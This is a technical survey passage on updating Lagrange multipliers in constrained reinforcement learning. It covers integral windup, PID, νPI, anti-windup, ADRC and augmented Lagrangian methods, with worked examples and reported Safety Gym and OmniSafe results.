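A smaller step size would not shorten the recovery time. With η = 0.005, λ would have climbed only to 8, but it would also fall ten times more slowly and again need 334 updates. The recovery time is the length of the bad period multiplied by the violation during it and divided by the slack afterwards, here 1,000 × 1/3. With a corrected budget of 2.5 instead of 5, the slack is only 0.5 and the robot spends 2,000 updates on C.

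### The PID rule

PID controllers, which are common in industry, add two faster signals to the running total. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to set a learned multiplier this way. The designer chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, and sets the total I and the previous cost J_prev to zero. Each iteration then runs through five lines:

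1. Δ ← J_c − d. This is the current violation, which is negative when the policy is under budget.
2. ∂ ← max(0, J_c − J_prev). This is the rise in cost since the last iteration. A fall counts as zero, so the derivative term resists increases in cost but never decreases.
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ). The total of past violations cannot drop below zero, so a long safe period does not build up credit for later violations.
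4. λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. J_prev ← J_c.

With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is ordinary dual ascent with a step size of K_I.

In this example, the budget is 25, K_P = 0.25, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.1, and I starts at 100. If the cost goes from 35 to 45, Δ is 20, ∂ is 10 and I becomes 120, so λ = 5 + 1.2 + 1 = 7.2. If the cost then drops to 30, Δ is 5, ∂ is zero and I becomes 125, so λ = 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5. The penalty shrinks by about two thirds while the policy is still over budget. Dual ascent with the same K_I would have raised λ from 1.2 to 1.25.

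Adding a proportional term of strength β changes A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ in the spring equation. The added matrix damps any motion that changes the value of g and never amplifies motion. In the example with α = 4, setting β = 3 raises the friction from 1 to 4, just enough for x to approach 1 without overshooting, provided λ again starts at zero. A quadratic penalty on violation adds the same matrix, which links PI control to the augmented Lagrangian.

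The derivative term behaves more like extra mass. It makes x slower to accelerate in directions that change the constraint, but it also weakens the existing friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

Proportional control does little to fix windup. If the robot with the mistaken budget has the same accumulated term of 53 and a K_P of 1, correcting the budget changes Δ from 1 to −3, so λ drops at once from 54 to 50. The accumulated term must then fall to 6 before λ reaches 3, which takes 314 updates instead of the 334 needed without proportional control. The robot then alternates between B and C for about another 20 updates, because trying B raises Δ from −3 to −1, which raises λ by 2 and sends the robot back to C. The friction argument assumes that a policy changes gradually with λ, but this robot switches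 abruptly between B and C.

### Tests in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and trained it on four Safety Gym tasks:

| Task | Robot | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point, the simplest | 25 |
| CarButton1 | Car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Doggo, with 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | Doggo | 200 |

They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on each task and compared K_P = 0, which is dual ascent, with K_P = 0.25 and K_P = 1. Each point in their comparison averages four runs. They measured safety by summing the violation over all training iterations, counting iterations under budget as zero, because the final cost alone would not show the oscillations. A method that oscillates around the budget therefore scores badly even if its average cost equals the budget.

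With dual ascent, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly on most Safety Gym tasks. Proportional control reduced the total violation on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to noise level for K_I above 0.0001. In Stooke and colleagues' plot of final return against total violation on that task, some PI settings combined a high return with a low total violation that dual ascent did not reach at any K_I they tried.

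With a large enough K_I, dual ascent can also stop the cost from oscillating, but this lowers the return. On DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues compared dual ascent at K_I = 0.001 and K_I = 0.1 with PI control at K_I = 0.001. Dual ascent at K_I = 0.1 held the cost near the budget, but the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swung between its extremes for roughly the first 500 iterations. As a result, the policy learned almost nothing about reward for many iterations and ended with a lower return. PI control kept the weight fairly steady, so the policy could learn about reward at every iteration.

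On DoggoButton1, adding the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained under both dual ascent and PI control. Stooke and colleagues also raised the budget partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually towards the new budget. This gives anyone monitoring a live system more time to intervene, but reward improves more slowly.

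The controller needs smoothing because K_P multiplies the noise in the cost estimate as well as the violation. With K_P = 1, an error of 10 in an unsmoothed estimate changes λ by 10. Stooke and colleagues use a moving average for the proportional term, in which each new value has a weight of 5%, and measure the derivative over a gap of 15 iterations. This spreads the controller's fast response over a couple of dozen iterations.

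These results are good evidence that PI control makes K_I easier to choose when the budget is attainable. None of the tests used a budget known to be infeasible, so they show how λ approaches a finite value but not how it behaves when no such value exists.

### Rewards on a different scale

Because the optimal λ scales with the rewards, a designer who multiplies every reward by 10 also has to multiply the starting value of λ and all three gains by 10, or the controller will respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

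β = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖

At λ = 1, reward and cost then contribute equally to the policy update, whatever their units. Computing the ratio requires no extra data because training already estimates both gradients.

They tested the idea on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, keeping K_I at 0.001 and K_P at 0.1. Without the ratio, the three runs learned very differently. Their multipliers differed by orders of magnitude, and the one for the largest rewards had not settled by the end of training. With the ratio, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical. Experiments with dual ascent and on DoggoGoal2 gave similar results.

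The ratio makes a runaway multiplier easier to recognise in the log, because a λ of 53 now always means that the cost part of the update is 53 times as long as the reward part. But the ratio may also worsen the noise problem near the lowest reachable cost, where the estimated cost gradient is mostly error. Dividing by that gradient's length scales the error up to the length of the reward gradient, and λ then multiplies it again.

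### Momentum, νPI and resets

Many optimisers use *momentum*, which carries part of each step over into the next, to speed up ordinary training. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) show in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that applying momentum to λ makes the multiplier respond in the wrong direction.

Suppose the cost has been 10 over budget for a long time. With a step size of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, λ rises by 1 per update. If the violation drops to zero and stays there, dual ascent without momentum would hold λ constant, but with momentum, λ keeps rising by 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, for a total of 9.

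Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum is a special case of their own controller, νPI, which is PI control with a moving average on the proportional term:

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ₀ + κ_p ξ_t + κ_i (e₀ + … + e_t)

Here e_t is the violation at update t, ξ_t is its moving average, and ν sets how slowly the average changes. The designer then keeps λ from falling below zero. Classical momentum with step size α and momentum m corresponds to ν = m and

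κ_i = α/(1 − m), κ_p = −αm/(1 − m)²

In the example, κ_i is 0.1 and κ_p is −0.9. The negative proportional gain reduces damping because it makes λ rise more slowly while the violation is getting worse and faster while it is improving. Nesterov momentum with a constant coefficient never has a positive κ_p either.

With a positive κ_p the response is the sensible one. Take ν = 0, κ_i = 0.01 and κ_p = 0.1, with a previous violation of 20. Dual ascent would add about 0.2 to λ in each of these cases:

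| New violation | Integral part | Proportional part | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 19 | +0.19 | −0.1 | +0.09 |
| 15 | +0.15 | −0.5 | −0.35 |

Sohrabi and colleagues also tested νPI outside reinforcement learning. In one task, they trained a neural network to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 data set while keeping no more than 30% of the parameters in each layer. Violations are in percentage points, and a negative value means training removed more of a layer's parameters than the constraint required.

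| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Violation, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | 84.1% | −27.8 to −5.2 |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | −26.3 to −2.3 |
| Momentum of −0.3 | 83.4% | −27.1 to −6.7 |
| Dual ascent with resets to zero | 85.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| νPI with κ_p = 8 | 86.2% | −1.7 to 0.1 |

Dual ascent left one layer with only about 2% of its parameters. νPI brought every layer close to the limit with a single setting. Momentum had the lowest test accuracy, but it overshot about as far as dual ascent did, so this task is weaker evidence against momentum than the algebra is. In a separate comparison, the overshoot shrank steadily as κ_p increased, but large values left the network over the limit.

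Dual ascent already performed well on a fairness task with ten constraints. Both it and νPI reduced the largest violation from about 20% to 1.7%, but νPI reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for dual ascent. The νPI result required ν = 0.99. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified the noise and made λ unstable. This instability is the more relevant result for reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are usually noisy.

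The resets in the table are *dual restarts*, an earlier remedy that sets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds with room to spare. They would end the robot's windup immediately. Once the budget changes to 5, C is under budget, so λ drops from 53 to zero and the robot starts earning again.

After the reset, λ = 0 and the robot follows A, which is 5 over budget. With η = 0.05, λ takes three updates to reach 0.75, where the robot switches to B. B is under budget by 1, so λ is reset to zero, which removes the penalty that made the robot switch, and the robot goes back to A. It follows A three times out of four, for an average cost of 8.5 against a budget of 5, and this average never improves.

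Sohrabi and colleagues list this kind of temporary compliance as one of three reasons why resets fail. The other two are noise in the estimate and rounding errors, either of which can make a constraint that only just holds appear to hold comfortably. Resets worked well for the image network, where the share of remaining parameters can be measured precisely during training.

If the budget is infeasible, exact costs never trigger a reset, and λ grows as before. Noisy cost estimates can trigger one by chance. For example, if the lowest-cost policy is 1 over budget and the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about one estimate in six falls below the budget and removes the penalty.

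### When the violation never ends

Suppose the lowest reachable cost is v above the budget and the policy has settled there. Δ equals v at every iteration and ∂ is zero. If the total was I₀ at the start, then after k iterations

λ = K_P v + K_I (I₀ + kv)

When the constraint violation stays at a constant v, the proportional term adds a constant to λ, the derivative term adds nothing, and the integral term grows by K_I v per iteration. For the robot with a budget of 1, setting K_P to 1 raises λ after 1,000 updates from 53 to 54. PID control can help λ converge faster if the budget has a finite multiplier, but if it doesn't, λ still grows without bound.

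Platt and Barr saw the same divergence in 1988. Given the contradictory constraints x = 0 and x = 1, their method settles on a compromise, but one multiplier goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. They remark that both multipliers could be limited to some large magnitude.

In the spring equation, the force αg∇g vanishes when g is zero or when ∇g is zero, as it is at a minimum of the cost. If the budget is infeasible, x can settle near such a minimum while g stays positive and λ keeps rising.

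Removing the integral term would stop the growth but also remove the guarantee of compliance. A proportional controller produces a penalty only while the constraint is violated. If the optimal λ is 2 and K_P is 0.5, the cost has to stay 4 above the budget to keep λ at 2. Only the integral term can hold λ positive at zero violation, so Stooke and colleagues regard it as necessary.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term grows rapidly when the constraint is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I). Under a constant violation v, I now levels off at v and λ at (K_P + K_I)v. But the average also decays to zero once the violation does, so the steady violation seen under proportional control returns.

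A penalty without memory has no windup. Yang and colleagues replace the multiplier with a *barrier*, a penalty that starts before the cost reaches the budget. Its effective weight is 1/(τm), up to a maximum of τ, where m is the remaining margin and τ is a constant that the designer picks. With τ = 20, the weight is 0.05 at a margin of 1, 5 at a margin of 0.01, and 20 for any policy over budget, however long the violation has lasted. An infeasible budget therefore leads to a fixed penalty weight of 20, which is visible in the configuration.

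### Anti-windup

Control engineers usually deal with windup by stopping the accumulation whenever the controller's output has hit a limit, since a larger total can't have any further effect there. The multiplier has one natural limit, at zero. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, design a guard for it. Without one, a constraint that holds comfortably would drive the total further and further below zero, and a later violation would go unpunished until the total had climbed back. Their controller sets

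λ = max(0, ξ + k_p g), ξ̇ = k_i(λ − ξ)

where g is the violation and ξ is the stored total. When the output is stuck at zero, ξ decays back to zero. When λ is positive, ξ grows at the rate k_i k_p g, like any integral. A constant positive violation therefore still produces linear growth. Centorrino and colleagues assume from the outset that the problem has an optimal solution with finite multipliers, so their convergence results don't cover infeasible budgets.

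An uncapped multiplier can always rise further, so its growth never triggers an anti-windup rule unless the designer also sets a multiplier cap, λmax. *BCPPO* (2026), a variant of PPO, uses both the rule and the cap. If the next total would push λ above λmax while the policy is over budget, the rule discards that total and keeps the old one. It does the same if the next total would push λ below zero while the policy is under budget. *BCPPO* proves only that the total cannot grow while λ is stuck at a limit, and explicitly does not claim that the multiplier or the policy converges.

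Freezing the total matters because PID code stores it separately from λ. Suppose the robot's λ is capped at 10, with the same 1,000 updates at a budget of 1 and no proportional term. If the software clips only the output, λ stops at 10 while the stored total, multiplied by K_I, climbs to 53. After the budget is corrected to 5, λ stays at 10 for 287 updates, and the robot takes 334 updates in all to leave C, the same as without the cap. If the software instead freezes the total when λ reaches 10, the robot leaves C after 47 updates.

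A softer guard feeds the amount clipped from λ back into the controller, so the integral shrinks while λ is at its limit. Much of the windup remains if this feedback is too weak, but making it too strong stops the integral term from having an effect.

### Disturbance-rejection control

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) goes beyond PID by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates everything that affects the cost, from policy changes to noise, as a single disturbance and adjusts λ to cancel it. The method also replaces the fixed budget, d, with a moving target, r, that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost is initially steady at 60, the budget is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50.

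Substituting the estimated disturbance into the formula for λ again gives a PID rule, applied to J_c − r, with one extra term for the curvature of the target. The rule's gains depend on ω, the speed at which the estimate adapts. The integral gain, for example, is ω times a constant. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω for stability and estimate it during training from recent changes in cost.

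They compared dual ascent, PID and ADRC with four reinforcement learning algorithms in the OmniSafe library. Each cell below gives the percentage of violations during training, followed by the average cost. The cost budget is 25. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm, and Racecar is a more agile version of the simulated car.

| Algorithm and task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 80.9%, 54.2 | 72.3%, 49.0 | 47.1%, 30.1 |
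| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64.3%, 43.7 | 49.3%, 30.9 | 34.0%, 22.0 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75.3%, 42.6 | 73.3%, 41.6 | 71.2%, 39.7 |
| TD3, CarPush | 80.9%, 43.4 | 70.5%, 38.9 | 40.6%, 20.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. The benefit varies, as the table shows. With TD3 on RacecarGoal it is within the variation between runs, and PPO with ADRC still averaged a cost of 30 against a budget of 25. These figures are averaged over all of training, including the early unsafe period. In a separate test of final policies on Swimmer, ADRC cut PPO's violation rate from 28.0% to 14.2% with almost the same reward.

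Both parts of the method seem to contribute. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the adaptation speed ω, compared with 79% for PID. But the PID baseline used one set of gains throughout, while ADRC computed its effective gains from the data, so a better-tuned PID controller might have narrowed the gap. ADRC is also sensitive to its settings, and changing one of its two control gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate in the same task from 20% to 70%.

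The stability result does not help with an infeasible budget. Under it, the cost converges to d for any real number d, even a budget of −10 for a robot whose cost can never be negative. The result relies on a simplified model in which each unit of λ pushes the cost down equally hard, no matter how low the cost already is. This assumption fails for the three-policy robot beyond λ = 3, where a larger multiplier has no effect on its cost. Zhang and colleagues call the model a local abstraction and do not claim convergence for actual policies.

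The moving target reduces windup early in training because the controller accumulates J_c − r instead of J_c − d. If the cost stays at 60 for 50 updates, the total reaches about 1,070 instead of 1,750. If the cost never comes down, the reduction levels off at 700, which equals 20 updates' worth of violation. After that, the total grows by 35 per update, as it would under PID.

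## Augmented Lagrangian methods

Platt and Barr stopped their signal decoder from oscillating by adding a quadratic penalty on the violation. Such a penalty alone holds the cost near the budget but not exactly at it. The augmented Lagrangian combines the penalty with a multiplier and can meet the budget exactly. There is also a proof of how the method behaves when the budget is infeasible.

### A quadratic penalty on its own

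A designer can try to enforce a budget without any multiplier by training on

J_r − (ρ/2) max(0, J_c − d)²

Each extra unit of cost then increases the penalty by ρ times the current violation. The violation is zero at the budget, so a slight excess adds almost no penalty, and the policy will exceed the budget whenever extra cost increases return.

The three-policy robot chooses among A (return 10, cost 10), B (return 6, cost 4) and C (return 0, cost 2), and can mix them. With a budget of 5, it mixes A and B, and each extra unit of cost adds 2/3 of a unit of return. It increases the share of A until ρ times the violation reaches 2/3, so it exceeds the budget by 2/(3ρ). The violation is 0.67 for ρ = 1, 0.067 for ρ = 10 and 0.0067 for ρ = 100, and approaches zero only as ρ goes to infinity. In general, the remaining violation is about λ*/ρ, where λ* is the optimal multiplier.

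A very large ρ makes training harder. For the problem of minimising x²/2 subject to x = 1, the quadratic penalty gives x = ρ/(1 + ρ), so reaching x = 0.99 requires ρ = 99. The penalised objective then has a curvature of 100, so gradient descent converges only if its learning rate is below 0.02.

Penalising the violation itself instead of its square removes the bias. For the robot, any weight above 2/3 makes a cost of exactly 5 the best choice. However, the gradient now jumps at the budget, and the designer must choose a weight above λ* without knowing λ*. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of P3O, an earlier method of this kind, and adds that larger weights increase its estimation errors.

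### Adding a multiplier

In 1969, Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each proposed keeping the quadratic penalty and adding a multiplier. For a constraint that the cost must equal d, the objective becomes:

J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (ρ/2)(J_c − d)²

An extra unit of cost now lowers the policy's objective by λ + ρ(J_c − d), the *effective multiplier*. The robot settles where this equals 2/3, so its violation is (2/3 − λ)/ρ. If λ is 2/3, the violation is zero for any positive ρ, because the effective multiplier reaches 2/3 without any contribution from the quadratic term.

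The method finds this λ by alternating between finding the best policy for the current λ and adding ρ times the violation to λ. With ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0, the robot's best cost is 8.33. The violation of 3.33 raises λ to 0.67, and the robot meets the budget exactly in the next round. The quadratic penalty alone, with the same ρ, would have left the robot 3.33 over budget.

The quadratic term also determines the right mixture. At λ = 2/3, A, B and all their mixtures tie under the ordinary Lagrangian, but under the augmented Lagrangian the only best choice is the mixture of one part A to five parts B, which has a cost of 5.

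The squared term depends on expected cost, so the designer can't turn it into a fixed reward for each step. But policy-gradient methods need only the gradient, ∇J_r − (λ + ρ(J_c − d))∇J_c, so each policy update is an ordinary Lagrangian update with the effective multiplier in place of λ.

Adding a finite ρ can also solve problems that no multiplier solves alone. In Ramirez and colleagues' example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a set level, every penalty weight gave a solution at one end of the range. With a level of 0.5, the correct answer is x = π/6 and λ* is about 0.58. At this λ, the augmented Lagrangian has a local minimum at π/6 once ρ exceeds about 1.54, and that minimum becomes global once ρ exceeds about 4.62.

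*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) restates the general result that, under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution has a finite threshold for ρ above which the augmented Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction around the solution. Gradient descent can then converge to that solution. The threshold depends on the solution, so it is unknown before training.

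### The form for a cost budget

A cost budget is an upper limit, so the quadratic term should not punish a policy for being well within it. The standard remedy adds an unused amount p ≥ 0, requires J_c − d + p = 0, and chooses the best p for each policy. This gives:

L_ρ(π, λ) = J_r − (1/2ρ) [ max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))² − λ² ]

When λ + ρ(J_c − d) is positive, this expands to the previous formula. Otherwise the penalty is constant, so only the reward affects policy updates. The penalty becomes constant when the cost is at least λ/ρ below the budget. For example, with a budget of 25, λ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the penalty affects updates only when the cost is above 21.

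The multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))

This update is dual ascent with step size ρ. The right-hand side is the effective multiplier at the policy just found. That policy balances the gradients of return and cost as it would under an ordinary Lagrangian with the same multiplier, so the update uses this value as the multiplier in the next round.

In deep learning, λ often has its own step size η, smaller than ρ. Suppose η is 0.01 and ρ is 0.05, and the violation takes the values from the earlier example of delay:

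| Violation | λ after its update | Effective multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

λ is still rising at the end, but the effective multiplier peaks together with the violation and then falls. This quick response is the friction that the quadratic penalty adds to the spring equation.

### The equivalence with PI control

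A PI controller with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.05 would produce exactly the last column of the table. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien write such a controller as *optimistic* dual ascent, which adds a multiple ω of the latest change in violation to each update:

λ ← λ + η × violation + ω × (change in violation)

At the third row, this adds 0.01 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.70 to the multiplier, raising it from 0.65 to 1.35. The augmented Lagrangian method stores a smaller λ and adds the proportional part when it updates the policy, while the PI controller stores the sum.

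Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints the two methods produce the same sequence of policies if ω = ρ and the starting multipliers correspond. The result holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam, because both methods give it the same gradients. To check this, they minimised x²/2 subject to eˣ = e, starting from x = 2, and the two paths coincided.

For inequalities, the two methods apply the floor at zero at different points in the calculation, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a weaker result, that the two methods are stable at the same solutions if each constraint either has a positive multiplier or holds strictly. This result covers behavior near a solution and does not show that training reaches one.

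With exact costs and an infeasible budget, however, the violation is always positive, so neither floor takes effect. The two methods then follow the same path, as they do for equalities. Once the violation has settled at its minimum v, the effective multiplier rises by ηv per update in both methods. Adding a quadratic penalty to dual ascent can't prevent this growth, and neither can proportional control.

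The equivalence also clarifies the proportional gain K_P, which plays the role of ρ. A larger gain allows training to settle at more of the local solutions and damps oscillation. Above a finite threshold, small disturbances near a solution die out without oscillating. But if the gain is too large, the problem becomes *ill-conditioned*, meaning it curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, which slows training.

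The best gain depends on the unknown solution, so the designer still has to tune it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest adopting the schedules that optimisation software uses for ρ. In their one-dimensional problem, they doubled the gain whenever a step reduced the violation by less than 1%, unless the violation was already below 0.01. This reduced the multiplier's overshoot, and x reached its target without crossing it.

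The equivalence between PI multiplier updates and the augmented Lagrangian method assumes one gradient step on the policy between multiplier updates. If training takes ten steps with the PI multiplier held constant, only the first matches. The other nine optimise the ordinary Lagrangian, whereas the augmented Lagrangian's effective multiplier would keep changing with the cost. Policy updates that use second derivatives also break the equivalence, because the PI version lacks the curvature of the quadratic term. In both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

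This limits what the theorem explains in reinforcement learning. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien offer it as a basis for the damping that Stooke and colleagues observed, but those experiments used PPO, which normally takes many gradient steps on each batch of episodes. The cost estimates were also noisy, but the proof assumes exact ones.

### Least violation with an unbounded multiplier

If no policy can meet the budget, one might hope for the policy with the highest return among those that violate it least. Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, prove that the augmented Lagrangian method approaches such a solution on convex problems. They build on Chiche and Gilbert (2016), who proved that the method can handle infeasible convex problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

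Dai and Zhang consider the *shifted problem*, in which the constraints move by the smallest amount that makes them attainable. For a single cost budget, this means replacing d with c_min, the lowest reachable cost. Their main condition is that the shifted problem has an optimal multiplier. If it does, and ρ never drops below some positive value, then:

- the violation never increases from one update to the next,
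- it converges to the smallest possible violation,
- the multipliers diverge.

The three-policy robot with a budget of 1 meets this condition. Its shifted budget is 2, for which every λ of 3 or more is optimal. With ρ = 0.2 and λ starting at zero, the method proceeds as follows:

| Update | Best policy for the current λ | Violation | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/18 A, 17/18 B | 3.33 | 0.67 |
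| 2 | B | 3 | 1.27 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 1.87 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 5/6 B, 1/6 C | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| 6 | C | 1 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | C | 1 | 202 |

The robot reaches its lowest-cost policy at the sixth update and stays there, while λ rises by 0.2 per update forever. The two results are compatible because every λ above 3 leads to the same policy. Although λ diverges, every value it takes along the way is optimal for the shifted budget.

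Dai and Zhang's proof compares λ with a reference multiplier u. This multiplier starts at an optimal value for the shifted problem and rises by ρv per update, where v is the smallest possible violation, and it remains optimal throughout. Each update shrinks the squared gap between λ and u by at least (ρe)², where e is the excess violation above v. Since the squared gap can't fall below zero, e must converge to zero. If u starts at 3 in the example, the gap narrows from 3 to 1 over five updates and then stays at 1 while both multipliers go to infinity.

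The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The robot that chooses a speed a, with reward a and cost 2 + a², has no optimal multiplier at its shifted budget of 2. With a budget of 1, λ still grows without limit and the robot slows towards a standstill, its least-violating policy.

Constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions are linear programs, so they satisfy the condition whenever any policy exists. But the theorem also requires the best policy at every update, which neural-network training doesn't provide. If a learner does find the best policy at every update and has a single infeasible budget, ordinary dual ascent gives the same result in the three-policy example. Its λ only rises, so the cost of the best policy never increases, and the robot ends up on C.

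With several constraints, the least-violating solution depends on their units, because the method minimises the sum of squared violations. For Platt and Barr's contradictory constraints x = 0 and x = 1, the compromise is x = 0.5. Writing the second constraint as the equivalent 10x = 10 moves the compromise to about 0.99. A designer who limits both collisions and battery use could change which limit the robot violates more by measuring energy in different units.

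### Stuck points and growing penalties

A neural-network policy can stop improving while its cost still exceeds a feasible budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the lowest cost near the current network weights is 12, but very different weights would reach 8. At that local minimum, the cost gradient is zero, so the penalty's gradient is also zero, however large the multiplier is. Optimisation researchers call this an *infeasible stationary point*.

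Curtis, Gould and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, accept this possibility for general smooth problems. They weight the objective by μ instead of weighting the violation by ρ, so μ corresponds to 1/ρ, and a μ near zero means an extreme penalty. If their algorithm runs indefinitely, they prove that it ends in one of three ways:

- Every limit point is an infeasible stationary point.
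- μ stays away from zero, and some of the iterates approach points that satisfy the optimality conditions.
- μ goes to zero and every limit point is feasible, though optimality then requires a further condition.

Their algorithm raises the penalty by *steering*. At each iteration, it compares the planned step with one chosen only to reduce the violation. If the planned step reduces the violation too little by comparison, the algorithm lowers μ and recomputes the step.

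They tested six versions on 383 standard problems and compared them on the 323 that at least one version solved or reported as stuck. Among the line-search versions, the basic method failed on 25 problems and the steered one on 3. A third version, which switched steering off once μ fell to 0.0001, failed on 16. Allowing a severe penalty therefore helped, but the software had accurate gradients and second derivatives. In policy training, a severe penalty also multiplies the noise in the cost gradient.

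The software reports an infeasible stationary point only when the violation is above 0.00001, small changes can hardly reduce it, and μ is at most 0.00000001, which corresponds to a ρ of at least 100 million. Curtis and colleagues include the last requirement to avoid giving up while the algorithm might still find a feasible solution. Their test for infeasibility thus explicitly requires a nearly maximal penalty.

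Poor multiplier estimates can also send the policy in a bad direction, so some augmented Lagrangian methods *safeguard* the estimates by limiting their size. Curtis and colleagues use such a limit in their theory, but it can rise as the accuracy targets tighten, and they set it to infinity in their software. A stricter safeguard keeps every stored multiplier in a fixed range, or box, such as 0 to 10.

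A fixed box limits λ but not necessarily the effective multiplier, λ + ρ(J_c − d). For the robot with a budget of 1 and ρ fixed at 0.2, λ stops at 10 and the effective multiplier at 10.2. But many schedules raise ρ whenever the violation fails to shrink, and under an infeasible budget the violation eventually stops shrinking for good. After 20 doublings, ρ and the effective multiplier are both about 210,000 while λ is still 10, so a log of λ alone would not show this growth.

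### APPO

Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO) applies the augmented Lagrangian to PPO. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of episodes and clips its objective to limit how much the policy can gain from moving far from the one that collected the data. APPO also clips the cost estimate, then uses the higher, more cautious of the clipped and unclipped values. It re-estimates the cost as the policy changes, so its effective multiplier can change during these gradient steps.

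APPO updates λ with the standard formula and also adjusts the penalty coefficient, written ρ here. The algorithm multiplies ρ by a constant growth factor if the violation exceeds 1/ρ, or if the cost falls too far below the budget while the penalty is active. Dai and colleagues prove that a finite ρ is enough for the augmented problem to have the same feasible optimal solutions as the constrained one.

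APPO was compared with seven other methods on eight tasks. For six of those tasks, the table gives the return and then the cost for APPO, dual ascent and PID control, each with its 95% confidence interval. In the Run task, the cost is speed. In Circle, robots earn reward for moving fast near a circle but incur cost for leaving a safe zone.

| Task and budget | APPO | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
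| Ant Run, 103.12 | 1062.9 ± 4.4, 102.2 ± 6.6 | 997.5 ± 8.8, 80.9 ± 7.6 | 1038.6 ± 6.2, 100.8 ± 6.8 |
| Humanoid Run, 20.14 | 4989.2 ± 2.3, 18.8 ± 2.7 | 4953.5 ± 4.9, 13.7 ± 3.6 | 4989.8 ± 2.1, 16.6 ± 2.1 |
| Car Circle, 3 | 1262.9 ± 52.6, 2.1 ± 2.3 | 1239.5 ± 45.2, 1.8 ± 2.8 | 1204.8 ± 39.4, 2.1 ± 2.1 |
| Point Goal, 25 | 23.6 ± 4.1, 24.3 ± 19.7 | 16.2 ± 2.9, 22.2 ± 5.3 | 11.3 ± 5.6, 24.8 ± 30.0 |
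| Car Goal, 25 | 28.1 ± 4.3, 18.5 ± 25.0 | 28.1 ± 6.9, 20.2 ± 11.6 | 15.5 ± 5.3, 24.2 ± 30.4 |
| Car Button, 25 | 2.2 ± 2.4, 23.9 ± 52.3 | 1.8 ± 2.6, 23.9 ± 42.4 | 1.0 ± 2.0, 20.7 ± 30.7 |

APPO achieves a clearly higher return than dual ascent on Ant Run and Point Goal, but it ties with PID control on Humanoid Run and with dual ascent on Car Goal. On Car Button, Dai and colleagues claim an average improvement of 41% over other methods, but the interval around APPO's return is wider than the return. APPO's cost interval on that task reaches 76, so the data don't show that it stayed within its budget of 25.

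The evidence on oscillation is more convincing. On Ant Run, APPO's cost settled close to the budget, while the costs under dual ascent and PID control kept oscillating around it. When Dai and colleagues changed the budget to 60 or 140, APPO's cost also settled near the new value and oscillated less than under dual ascent.

They also tuned several methods on Point Goal with a budget of 50, then reused the same settings with a budget of 25. APPO adapted to the new budget. A version with only the quadratic penalty and no multiplier controlled the cost less well, as one would expect from its λ*/ρ bias.

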